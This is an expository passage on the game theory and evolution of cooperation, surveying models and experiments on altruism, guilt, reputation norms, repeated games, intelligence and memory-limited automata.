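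For larger groups, they suggest that an agent could weigh the average of the other players' payoffs instead of the sum. This would raise the threshold a great deal in the seven-player public goods game, where λ would have to exceed 1 − k/n, or about 0.77. The agent would then have to count the others' average payoff more than three times as much as its own. A concern weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the modeller adds up other people's payoffs or averages them.

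### Whether concern survives selection

When every player's α is above 0.25, everyone in the donation game helps, but a selfish newcomer still earns one point more than the others. In an evolutionary model, selfishness therefore spreads until nobody helps, so the level of concern that is best for the group may not last.

Economists study this problem with models in which evolution acts on what agents want instead of directly on what they do. Each agent inherits an α and chooses the action it most prefers, but how well it reproduces depends only on its own payoff, not on the total it was trying to maximise. Alger (2023) reviews three decades of this work in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* and finds that the result depends heavily on whether agents can see one another's preferences and on who meets whom.

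Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, showed that visible concern can pay for itself. In their model, two partners each choose an amount of effort, x and y, and the one who chooses x receives

(m + ky)x − x².

The number m sets the basic return on effort, and k sets how each partner's effort affects the other's return. In teamwork k is positive, because one person's effort makes the other's more productive. When two people fish the same lake k is negative, because each leaves less for the other. If the partners can see each other's α, evolution settles at

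α = k/(2 − k).

With m = 10 and k = 0.5, the stable α is one third. Two selfish partners would earn 44.4 each, while two with the stable α work harder and earn 46.9. A selfish newcomer's payoff depends on whether its partner can see what it is like:

| Pairing | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Carer with another carer | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Selfish newcomer with a carer | 46.5 | 47.3 |

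A carer that can see that a newcomer is selfish expects less effort from it and reduces its own from 7.5 to about 7.3. That small reduction leaves the newcomer worse off than the carers. If the carer cannot tell, it keeps working at 7.5, and the newcomer does better than the carers. More generally, Alger reports that when preferences are hidden and partners meet at random, evolution favours agents that maximise their own payoff.

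Even when agents can see how much their partners care, they evolve to care much less than would be best for everyone. Two partners who valued each other's payoff as much as their own would earn 50 each, but the level of concern that evolves is only a third of that, because caring benefits an agent only to the extent that it leads its partner to put in more effort.

Agents can also gain from visible spite. When k is negative, the stable α is negative too, so agents will give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off. In an example from Alger, two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A visibly spiteful fisher chooses about 4.5, which leads a selfish partner to cut back to about 3.9, and the spiteful one earns slightly more than 16. The spite acts as a credible threat to overfish. If k is zero, neither partner's effort affects the other's return on effort, and the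 stable α is zero as well. Donation games are like this because the helper's loss and the recipient's gain do not depend on whether the recipient also helps, so being visibly kind gives a selfish partner no reason to help.

Concern can survive in such games if carers tend to meet one another. Suppose helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient, and let r be the chance that a rare type of agent meets its own type, beyond what random mixing would produce. A few helpers in a selfish population earn rb − c on average, while nearly everyone else earns 0. Helping therefore spreads if r exceeds c/b, a condition known as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. Full siblings have an r of 0.5 and first cousins 0.125, so at b = 4 and c = 1 the rule favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. Neighbours who copy one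 another can produce the same effect without shared genes.

Alger and her fellow economist Jörgen Weibull combined this kind of sorting, called assortment, with visible preferences. They found that the stable α equals r when neither partner's effort affects the other's return. It is higher than r for teamwork and lower for competition over a shared resource. Evolution could therefore make family members more generous to each other in some environments than in others. Alger suggests that Arctic whale hunting rewarded teamwork, while farming was arguably closer to the competitive case.

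When preferences are hidden but carers still tend to meet carers, Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours something other than concern. They call the resulting type *Homo moralis*. It maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if its partner did the same.

The weight κ equals r. This agent acts partly on Kant's question of what would happen if everyone behaved this way, and it never considers its partner's welfare. In the donation game it helps when κ exceeds c/b, and an altruist helps when α exceeds c/b, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

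Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that *Homo moralis* beats ordinary altruists. They found that the original definition can count *Homo moralis* as stable even in games where its behaviour is undefined because no equilibrium exists. They tried two fixes. Under the first, altruists win as soon as the two types behave differently, and under the second, the two types behave almost the same. Both sides agree that assortment can sustain help between agents that cannot see each other's motives, but they disagree about whether concern for others would motivate that help.

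Beren Millidge lists some looser conditions in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memory of past dealings. He adds that agents must have limited computing power. On his account, values such as "thou shalt not steal" are rules of thumb for agents who cannot work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could always work it out might still cooperate, but it would not need the values. If this conjecture is right, selection might favour prosocial values less as agents became more intelligent.

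### Guilt as a substitute for concern

Guilt can also make an agent cooperate. If guilt lowers an agent's utility by γ each time it defects, cooperating in a single round becomes worthwhile when γ exceeds c. Here γ takes the place of αb in the formula for concern, although the agent may not care about its partner at all.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han tested whether such a costly feeling could spread in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023, later published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*). Their agents played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and tended to copy more successful agents. Some always cooperated, and others always defected without guilt. The remaining four types began by defecting and could feel guilty about it. They differed in whether guilt made them start cooperating, and in whether they felt it regardless of their partner or only when the partner felt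 guilty too. The paper uses "social guilt" for the kind that depends on the partner's guilt, and agents with it bear an extra cost, γₛ, for finding out what the partner feels.

When any agent could meet any other, only social guilt spread. Agents who felt guilty regardless of their partner began to cooperate with remorseless defectors, who exploited them. Agents with social guilt did not, so their guilt had the protection that the fixed concern in Albarracin and colleagues' model lacked. They have the advantage over remorseless defectors in a game of Ω rounds if

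γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

With ten rounds, b = 4 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 27. If guilt reduces an agent's payoff by 1 per defection, agents can therefore give up at most about 2.4 in payoff to read their partners. With b = 2, the limit falls to about 0.7.

Guilt also has to carry a large enough penalty to sustain cooperation. If the penalty is smaller than the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, agents that feel guilty but keep defecting do better than those that start cooperating. If it is much larger, unconditional cooperators replace guilt-prone agents because they never incur the penalty, and defectors that feel no guilt then exploit the cooperators. Cooperation peaked when the penalty was about equal to the payoff given up by cooperating.

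Guilt survived more easily when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated over a wide range of costs, from about 1 to 8, when b = 2 and reading others cost little. On networks of 1,000 agents where a few had far more connections than the rest, even guilt that ignored the partner became common when b = 4. Clusters of cooperative agents protected this kind of guilt from exploiters, so agents who felt it could avoid the cost of reading others.

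The simulations start with guilt already present in some agents, so they can show whether it spreads but not how it arises. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock adds that it is unclear what would count as a verifiable loss for an AI. A chatbot can apologise without losing anything, and one with bad intentions could feign remorse and then offend again. The protection that social guilt gives depends on whether agents can tell real guilt from feigned guilt.

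### Judging from someone else's viewpoint

Perspective-taking can also raise cooperation among agents who feel neither guilt nor concern for others. People often help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, hoping to keep a good reputation themselves. This works well if everyone agrees about who is good, but people see different events and misinterpret some of them.

*A mathematical look at empathy* (Masuda and Santos, 2019) illustrates the problem with three people. Alice thinks Bob is bad, perhaps because she once saw him refuse to help somebody, so she refuses to help him. Chloe, who is watching, thinks Bob is good. If Chloe judges from her own viewpoint, she sees Alice refuse to help a good person and decides Alice is bad. If she judges from Alice's viewpoint, she sees Alice refuse to help someone Alice believed was bad, and may decide Alice did the right thing.

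Without perspective-taking, the mistake can spread even though no one has tried to cheat. Chloe may refuse to help Alice, and someone who still thinks well of Alice may then condemn Chloe.

Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) model this process in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. An observer judges a donor from the donor's viewpoint with probability E, and otherwise from its own. They call E empathy, but it measures only perspective-taking, since an observer with E = 1 need not wish anyone well. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those it considers good, and agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. Helping gives the recipient 5 units of payoff and takes 1 from the donor. Attempts to help fail 2% of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation equally often.

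Everyone in a population judges by the same rule, or norm. The researchers compared four, which differ only in how they treat someone dealing with a bad person:

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
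| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Chloe's change of viewpoint helps Alice under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but not under Shunning, which condemns every refusal to help. Under Shunning, perspective-taking instead protects someone who helps a recipient they believe to be good but the observer believes to be bad.

The model's equations show how disagreement affects reputations when everyone follows Stern Judging and helps only people they consider good. If observers always take the donor's viewpoint, an average member of the population looks good to about 96% of the others, while someone who never helps looks good to about 6%. If observers always use their own viewpoint, both figures are 50%. Reputation then carries no information, and people who never help receive as much help as everyone else without giving up anything to help others.

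In simulated populations of 100 agents, average cooperation rose from almost nothing to almost complete as E increased, depending on the norm. E had no effect under Scoring, because observers using that norm judge a donor only by whether the donor helped, regardless of their opinion of the recipient.

The best norm changed with the level of perspective-taking, E. When E was high, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Scoring. When E was close to zero, Scoring produced the most. Shunning always produced the least. Earlier studies favoured Stern Judging, but they assumed that everyone shared one opinion of each person, which in this model is equivalent to setting E to 1. A society whose members are poor at taking other people's perspectives may do better with a crude rule that rewards all help than with a subtle one they would misapply.

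### Whether perspective-taking spreads

Radzvilavicius and colleagues then let E evolve, starting with a population in which everyone helped only those they considered good. Under Shunning, the result depends on whether E starts above a threshold, which is about 0.19 by their formula with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors. If it does, perspective-taking increases until everyone always uses it, but otherwise perspective-taking dies out and people who never help take over.

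The dividing line gets lower as help becomes more valuable. If the benefit of helping is only twice the cost, E has to start above about 0.51. Without errors, the line would be exactly c/b, the same ratio that sets the threshold for concern in the donation game. An agent with enough concern helps immediately, but a population with enough perspective-taking only begins to evolve towards more of it.

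Under Stern Judging, perspective-taking also collapses if it starts low, but if it starts higher, it settles above one half without becoming universal. Under Simple Standing, it does not last. As it becomes more common, unconditional helpers enter the population and weaken its advantage, so it declines again. The population eventually becomes vulnerable to people who never help. The norm can therefore determine whether perspective-taking survives, even though the trait would benefit the whole society.

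The model also assumes that an observer (Chloe) knows what the donor (Alice) thinks of the recipient (Bob). Masuda and Santos ask how Chloe could find out, and whether she should still defer to Alice if she knows Bob better than Alice does. Deferring avoids conflict between Alice and Chloe, but it could leave Bob without help he deserves.

In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), two of whom helped create the model, note that taking another person's viewpoint requires mental effort, that not everyone can do it and that people often get it wrong. It also invites deception, because someone who wants to avoid helping can pretend to think badly of every person who needs help, and an observer who accepts that viewpoint will excuse every refusal.

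One proposed alternative to empathy is a public institution, in which a small group of observers pools its opinions and announces one reputation for each person. This removes disagreements about reputations, and nobody has to guess what a donor was thinking. Two observers usually produced as much cooperation as any larger group. The norms Stern Judging and Simple Standing worked best with strict institutions, which call a person good only if most or all of the observers agree. Scoring and Shunning worked best with tolerant ones, which can accept a single favourable opinion. Under Simple Standing, a strict institution produced more cooperation than private judgement, even when everyone judging privately took the donor's viewpoint.

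## How foresight, memory and learning can sustain cooperation

When two agents keep meeting, each can respond directly to how the other has treated it. In such a repeated game, even a completely selfish agent can have a reason to help if it looks far enough ahead. The agents don't need a reputation system, which lets people reward and punish others they have never dealt with.

### When helping pays

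Suppose a selfish agent plays the donation game repeatedly with the same partner. After each round there is a chance δ of another, so neither player knows which round will be the last. A known last round would change the reasoning. The partner plays a strategy called grim trigger, helping until the agent first fails to help and never helping again after that.

If the agent always helps, it earns b − c per round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the agent can expect (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If it declines in the first round, it earns b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good as declining when

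(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25. At δ = 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average, and the agent earns 6 by always helping and 4 by declining. At δ = 0.1, it earns about 3.3 by always helping, so declining is better. The ratio c/b is also the concern weight at which an agent becomes willing to help in a single round. An agent with no concern for its partner can therefore still have reason to help if they are likely enough to meet again.

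Foresight makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual refusal to help is also a stable outcome. If the partner never helps, the agent does best by never helping either, however high δ is.

The formula also assumes that the players recognise each other, remember whether anyone has defected, and give later rounds enough weight. An agent that gives the next round only 30% of the weight of this one will not help even at δ = 0.75, because 0.3 × 0.75 is 0.225, just below the threshold. The players also have to avoid mistakes, because with grim trigger a single accidental refusal ends the cooperation for good.

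A forgiving partner makes mistakes less costly. Suppose the partner always helps after the agent has helped, and after a refusal still helps with probability f. By helping now, the agent gives up c and raises its chance of getting b in the next round by 1 − f. Helping therefore pays when

δ(1 − f)b ≥ c.

At δ = 0.75, with b = 4 and c = 1, the partner can forgive up to two refusals in three. If it forgives more than that, a selfish agent will do better by never helping.

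### Groups sorted by test score

Proto and colleagues based their claim that intelligence is the main condition for a cooperative society on experiments with repeated games. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports results from 792 participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick. Participants first took a matrices test of 30 items, with 30 seconds for each. On a later day, those who had scored above the median played in one room and the rest in another. They were not told how the groups had been formed, and almost none of them guessed.

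Each player was matched with a random, anonymous partner, played until a random draw ended the match, and then moved on to a new partner. Play usually lasted 45 minutes in all. In the main game, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 48 units each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the partner 12. Defecting on a cooperative partner gained a player 2 units in that round but could lose them 23 in every later round. For these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 2/25, or 0.08.

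With δ = 0.75, 66 people played in high-scoring groups and 64 in low-scoring ones. Both sets of groups cooperated at similar rates at first, with no statistically significant difference for about the first 20 rounds. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups. In the low-scoring groups it ended at about 40%, which the researchers' later summary describes as a decline from the initial level.

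The high scorers were better at keeping cooperation going, but they did not seem to care more about their partners. When asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. But after a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, although none of the strategies the researchers identified made this a good move. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

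Small differences of this kind add up over a match, which lasts four rounds on average at δ = 0.75. If each player slips 1% of the time, a pair has a 92% chance of getting through four rounds without a slip, but at 5% the chance is only 66%. People who have just lost 36 units to a partner's slip may also be warier of the next partner. By the last five matches, an estimated 44% of low scorers were using a strategy of always defecting, compared with 4% of high scorers. In the low-scoring groups, constant defection earned about 29 units a round, while conditional cooperation would have earned about 36.

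Proto and colleagues then lowered δ to 0.5 with 110 new participants. Cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one high-scoring session where it rose, which suggests that high scorers were not simply inclined to cooperate. Cooperation was still possible in theory, because 0.5 is far above the 0.08 threshold, but it was riskier. Given the payoffs, a player choosing between conditional cooperation and constant defection should cooperate if at least 16% of partners are conditional cooperators at δ = 0.75, or at least 38% at δ = 0.5.

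The researchers also changed the game and the way they sorted people:

| Game | Groups sorted by | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | Matrices score | 130 | High scorers reached 80–90% cooperation, low scorers about 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.5 | Matrices score | 110 | Mostly low cooperation in both |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | Matrices score | 104 | High scorers compromised more |
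| Stag hunt and battle of the sexes | Matrices score | 102 | No significant difference in coordination |
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | Agreeableness | 114 | Agreeable groups began about 10 points higher, but the gap shrank |
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | Conscientiousness | 122 | Less conscientious groups cooperated over 15 points more |
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | Nothing (mixed groups) | 110 | Cooperation rose among both high and low scorers |

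In the stag hunt, each player gets 48 if both hunt the stag, while a player who hunts a hare gets a safe 25. Once both are hunting the stag, neither can gain by switching, even for one round. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to make matching plans but prefer different ones, and they can take turns getting their way. A player who breaks this pattern is immediately worse off. High scorers started taking turns somewhat sooner, but both groups kept to the pattern equally well once they had found it. In the version with a compromise, players are again tempted to exploit their partner, since doing so to one who compromises earns 52 instead of 48. The gap between the groups returned in this version.

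These comparisons are the best evidence that foresight and self-control explain the result, because a general difference in friendliness or motivation should also have appeared in the stag hunt. But the researchers could not assign people to be more or less intelligent, and the matrices test is only a proxy for intelligence. The groups in the main experiment were similar in measured personality and cultural background but may have differed in unmeasured ways.

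The personality results are harder to interpret. Agreeableness made people more cooperative before they knew anything about their partners. The difference became small with experience, although this comparison leaves out one unusual session of agreeable players. Conscientious people cooperated less because they were cautious, and cooperating first risks earning only 12. At δ = 0.75 self-interest already gave people good reason to cooperate, so concern for others could add little. Its small effect here therefore doesn't show that it hardly matters to cooperation in general.

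### Mistakes and mixed groups

People seldom deal only with others of similar ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), a follow-up with 214 participants in Heidelberg, compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups, using the same payoffs and δ = 0.75. The ranges of ability were not extreme, with IQs of 76 to 106 in the less intelligent half and 102 to 127 in the other half.

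This time cooperation rose in the low-scoring groups too, though more slowly and to a lower level. The difference in cooperation between high and low scorers is therefore better supported than the claim that cooperation declines among low scorers.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of mistake. A player makes an action error by choosing a move their strategy doesn't call for, perhaps through inattention. A player makes a transition error by losing track of where they are in the strategy, for example by forgetting that they meant to punish a defection. When high and low scorers played in separate groups, high scorers made action errors 2.8% of the time and low scorers 7.1%. For transition errors, the rates were 1.5% and 2.7%. These figures are estimates because strategies can't be observed directly. The researchers found which of four simple strategies best fitted each player's moves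 and counted the moves that didn't fit as errors.

In mixed groups, low scorers made fewer action errors and cooperated more. The share of low scorers whose moves best fitted constant defection fell from 29% to 13%. In the first 20 matches, low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups, and high-scoring groups about 10 points more. High scorers thus did slightly worse in mixed groups, but the overall average payoff was higher than when high and low scorers played separately.

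High scorers taught others by being stricter in mixed groups, where they were less likely to cooperate after a partner's defection than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with an evolutionary model in which players choose among grim trigger, constant defection and tit-for-tat. As errors become more common, the harsher strategies spread, and constant defection gains most. An error-prone group can therefore get stuck in mutual defection even if its members later make fewer mistakes.

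The source of a mistake seems to affect how harshly players respond to it. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in which the experimenters sometimes changed players' moves at random. Players who knew this became more lenient, perhaps because punishing a partner for bad luck cannot make the partner more careful.

### Knowing the other player's score

Participants in these experiments did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) gave some players this information. A line on the screen showed the player's own matrices score and a narrow range containing the partner's. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs and δ as before, and 100 people played 26 matches each. Disclosure reduced cooperation, and most of this effect faded only after half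 the matches were over.

When scores were disclosed, the odds that a player would open a match by cooperating fell by about 70%. By the tenth match, players who could see the scores opened with cooperation about 15 percentage points less often than those who could not. The effect was stronger when the two scores were far apart. Average payoffs were also lower with disclosure in the first half of the session, but the gap largely disappeared in the second half as players learned that defecting did not earn them more.

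Disclosure hurt the lower scorer in each pair most, raising that player's odds of cooperating in the first round of a match while the partner defected by about 80%. Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the damage to the higher scorers, whose odds of opening with cooperation fell by more than 75%. The lower scorers' odds also fell, by an estimated two thirds. That change was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the higher scorers'. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure hurt cooperation than that only the higher scorers reacted to it.

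The higher scorers' reasoning is also unclear. They may have expected to exploit a naive partner or feared that the partner would make mistakes. In the journal version, Lambrecht and colleagues (2024) describe it as a loss of trust.

Whether the more intelligent player took advantage of the other in the battle of the sexes game depended on the payoffs. When the better outcome paid 48 and the worse one 25, higher scorers used the disclosure of scores to push for the outcome they preferred. When the worse outcome paid only 12, they yielded more often, and the lower scorers' odds of getting their preferred outcome rose by 37%. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that players used the difference in scores to decide who should get more, perhaps because they disliked inequality.

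### Longer memories

Grim trigger needs almost no memory, because a player only has to know whether anyone has ever defected. A player who remembers more can tell a single defection from a habit of defecting. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) studied public goods games in which players could remember any number of past rounds and respond to them in any way. It found that longer memories make it easier for cooperation to evolve, especially in small groups, because they allow more strategies to stabilise it.

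*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that a player with a longer memory cannot always exploit one with a shorter memory. Some strategies that respond only to the other player's moves in the last n rounds are "partner" strategies. They never defect first, and they make full cooperation the other player's best response, even if that player remembers more than n rounds. A player with modest abilities can therefore avoid being exploited by a cleverer one, as long as it can keep track of a few moves and respond to them.

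More memory does not always help, though. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that memory helps little when another round is unlikely, since there is hardly any history to use. In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) studied strategies that cooperate only if both players' choices matched in each of the last K rounds. After one mistake, two such players have to defect together for K rounds before they can cooperate again. Intermediate values of K did best, because a long memory made it harder to recover.

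People may face a similar limit. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* varied how many past moves each participant could see. Cooperation rose sharply once participants could see any history, and was highest when they could see two rounds.

### Learning to cooperate through extortion

Most of these models use strategies fixed in advance. Agents that learn by trial and error find it harder to cooperate, because defecting usually earns a higher reward at first, and two selfish learners often settle on mutual defection before either discovers that cooperation could last. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way to get such agents to cooperate without giving them any concern for each other.

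Their agents played donation games of 100 rounds with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learning agent was a small neural network that could use all earlier rounds of the game. Its reward was its own payoff, so its α was zero. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was a set of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agent had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves alone.

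Weis and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement-learning method and one in which the agent learned to predict how games would unfold and simulated 15 rounds ahead before choosing. With both methods, agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 training runs from different random starting points.

The researchers then removed parts of the set-up to see what had led the agents to cooperate. The agents ended up defecting against each other when they were told at the start of each game who their opponent was, and also when they trained only against another learner, without the varied fixed strategies.

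To explain these results, Weis and colleagues examined the process in stages, first training an agent only against the fixed strategies. Because it met many different opponents, the agent learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, in which the agent adapts to what it has just seen without any change to its network.

They then stopped training this agent, which could still adapt within a game, and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned extortion. An extortioner might, for example, never help after a refusal and help only 60% of the time after receiving help. A partner that always helps then earns 0.6 × 2 − 1, or 0.2 per round, while one that always refuses earns zero. An adaptable partner therefore learns to always help, and the extortioner earns 2 − 0.6, or 1.4. The newcomers' actual strategies were more complicated,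 but they too used the first agent's readiness to adapt to take the larger share.

Next, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. Each tried to push the other into helping more, and each could adapt to that pressure. They began to cooperate more within single games, and training then reinforced the change until cooperation became their usual behaviour. In the full set-up, where all these steps happen at once, agents partway through training typically tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later.

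This also explains why the agents defected when they knew their opponent's identity. They no longer had to work out the opponent's strategy during the game, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes an agent worth extorting. Disclosure also reduced cooperation among Lambrecht and colleagues' participants, but probably for a different reason, since they could already adapt to their partners.

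The evidence for these steps is stronger for the agents that simulated the future than for those that used the standard method. Weis and colleagues ran the step-by-step breakdown only five times with the standard method, and some pairs of extortioners returned to defection after starting to cooperate. The networks were also tiny, and each game had only two players. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, because they also learn in context and train on varied material, but the experiment included no such models.

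### Partners who cannot retaliate

All of this cooperation requires each side to be able to make the other worse off, but neither has to care about the other. The frozen agent could not effectively make the newcomer worse off. It kept adapting to the newcomer's demands in every game, and because its training had stopped, it could never learn to make its own. Extortion led to equal treatment only when both agents could keep learning.

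A party can also be too weak to retaliate because it has little to withhold. Suppose that by refusing to help, the weaker party can take away only a share s of the benefit b, because the stronger one can get the rest elsewhere or by force. The condition for the stronger party to keep helping becomes

δ ≥ c/(sb).

With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if the weaker party can withhold only half the benefit. If it can withhold less than a quarter, the threshold is above 1, so no amount of foresight will give a selfish stronger party a reason to help, and greater intelligence would only make that party notice this sooner.

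In that situation the weaker party depends on the other's concern. A stronger agent with an α above 0.25 would help even someone who could do nothing in return. Smaller amounts of concern also help when some retaliation is possible. If the partner can withhold everything, an agent with α = 0.1 will keep helping at any δ above about 0.15, instead of only above 0.25.

Between equals, however, concern can weaken the threat that keeps a selfish partner cooperating. Suppose two selfish agents use grim trigger at δ = 0.5 and earn 3 each per round. If one came to care so much that it helped whatever the other did, the other could stop helping and earn 4 per round while the carer lost 1, reducing their combined payoff from 6 to 3. The balance thesis depends on cases like this. But the loss comes from helping unconditionally, which caring about someone doesn't require. A carer who thought ahead could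 refuse to help for a few rounds to win back the partner's cooperation.

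## How strategic calculation can undermine cooperation

Foresight sustains cooperation between selfish agents only while another round may follow. If both agents know which round will be the last, the same foresight can destroy cooperation from the first round onwards.

### When the last round is known

Suppose two selfish agents know that they will play the donation game exactly ten times, with b = 4 and c = 1. If both always helped, each would earn 30. But a partner cannot respond to a refusal in the last round, so both agents do best by refusing then. Each can predict that the other will refuse in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so helping in round nine gains them nothing and they refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first round, so both agents always refuse and earn 0.

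This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to know the payoffs and the number of rounds, and to be certain that the other is selfish and reasons correctly. Each must also be certain that the other is certain of this, and so on through roughly as many layers as there are rounds. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that people in experiments do not defect in every round.

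The argument fails at its first step if the agents care enough about each other. Two agents with an α above 0.25 help in round ten even though they will get nothing back, so neither has a reason to stop helping earlier.

### Players who cannot count to the end

The argument can also fail when players have limited memory. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the game theorist Abraham Neyman proved that selfish players who know which round is last can still come close to full cooperation if there is a limit on how complex their strategies can be. Some limit is realistic, since even a ten-round game has 2^1023 possible strategies, a number with 308 digits.

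Neyman's players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for helping and one for refusing forever. The number of states serves as the proxy for intelligence and limits how far a machine can count. While the partner keeps helping, a machine receives the same input every round, so it can identify round ten only by entering a new state each round. A plan to help for nine rounds and refuse in the tenth therefore takes ten states.

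Suppose that both players have only nine states and that the partner uses grim trigger. A machine that ever refuses must first do so by the ninth round. Refusing in the ninth round earns 4 in that round and nothing in the tenth, while helping in both earns 6. Refusing earlier is even worse. If both players use grim trigger, neither can gain by switching alone, so mutual help for all ten rounds is an equilibrium.

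The full theorem also covers machines that could easily count to the last round. Suppose a game has n rounds and mutual cooperation gives each machine 3 points per round. According to Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, if both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/k points per round. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, adds that the game must be long enough for the chosen k. With k = 10, machines with as many as n^10 states could still average more than 2.9 points per round.

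Such large machines cannot count the rounds because following the equilibrium's pattern of moves uses all their memory. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this "exhausting" the machine and considers it the approach's main drawback, because noise would break such a complicated pattern.

The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the theorem in 1994. As Halpern explains, they showed that only one player needs a limit. If that player has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where

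c = ε / (12(1 + ε)),

both can average more than 3 − ε in a long enough game. Here ε is the shortfall from full cooperation. With ε = 0.3 and 1,000 rounds, the formula allows about 600,000 states. They also found a size at which cooperation becomes impossible. If both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For ten rounds that means 512 states, roughly enough to prepare a separate response to every sequence of moves the partner could make.

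Two selfish players with nine states each can therefore earn 30 apiece from ten rounds of the donation game, while two players with 512 states each earn nothing. The rules are the same and α is zero in both cases, so greater intelligence alone lowers welfare, as the balance thesis requires. This is the cleanest case available because it rests on a proof rather than a simulation whose settings might be unusual.

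The proof has narrow assumptions, though. The game must end at a known time, as a temporary contract or a term of office does, players must never make mistakes, and capability means only memory. The theorems also show which outcomes are stable but not which ones players will reach, and players with small memories can still get stuck in constant defection.

One capable player does much less damage to cooperation than two. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers a long game in which using memory reduces one player's payoff but not the other's. In one equilibrium, the first player uses tit-for-tat, which needs little memory, while the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over ten rounds of the donation game, those strategies would earn 26 and 31, a total of 57 compared with 60 for full cooperation. When both players can count the rounds, most of the loss comes from each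 knowing that the other can too.

### Evolving networks

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let ability evolve alongside behaviour. Each of their 50 agents had a small neural network that used both players' payoffs from the previous round to set the agent's probability of cooperating. As a proxy for intelligence, they counted the neurons between input and output, which could include up to ten for computation and another ten that stored the first group's earlier activity as memory. An agent with none of these neurons either always cooperated or always defected.

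In each generation, every agent played a repeated game with every other. Agents that earned more left more offspring, but each agent paid a penalty for its neurons. Mutations could add neurons, remove them or change the connections. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, for 50,000 generations a run. These were the payoffs per round:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
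|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would like the other to dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. Some cooperation therefore survives even in a single encounter. The rate is 23% in these simulations, compared with zero in the prisoner's dilemma.

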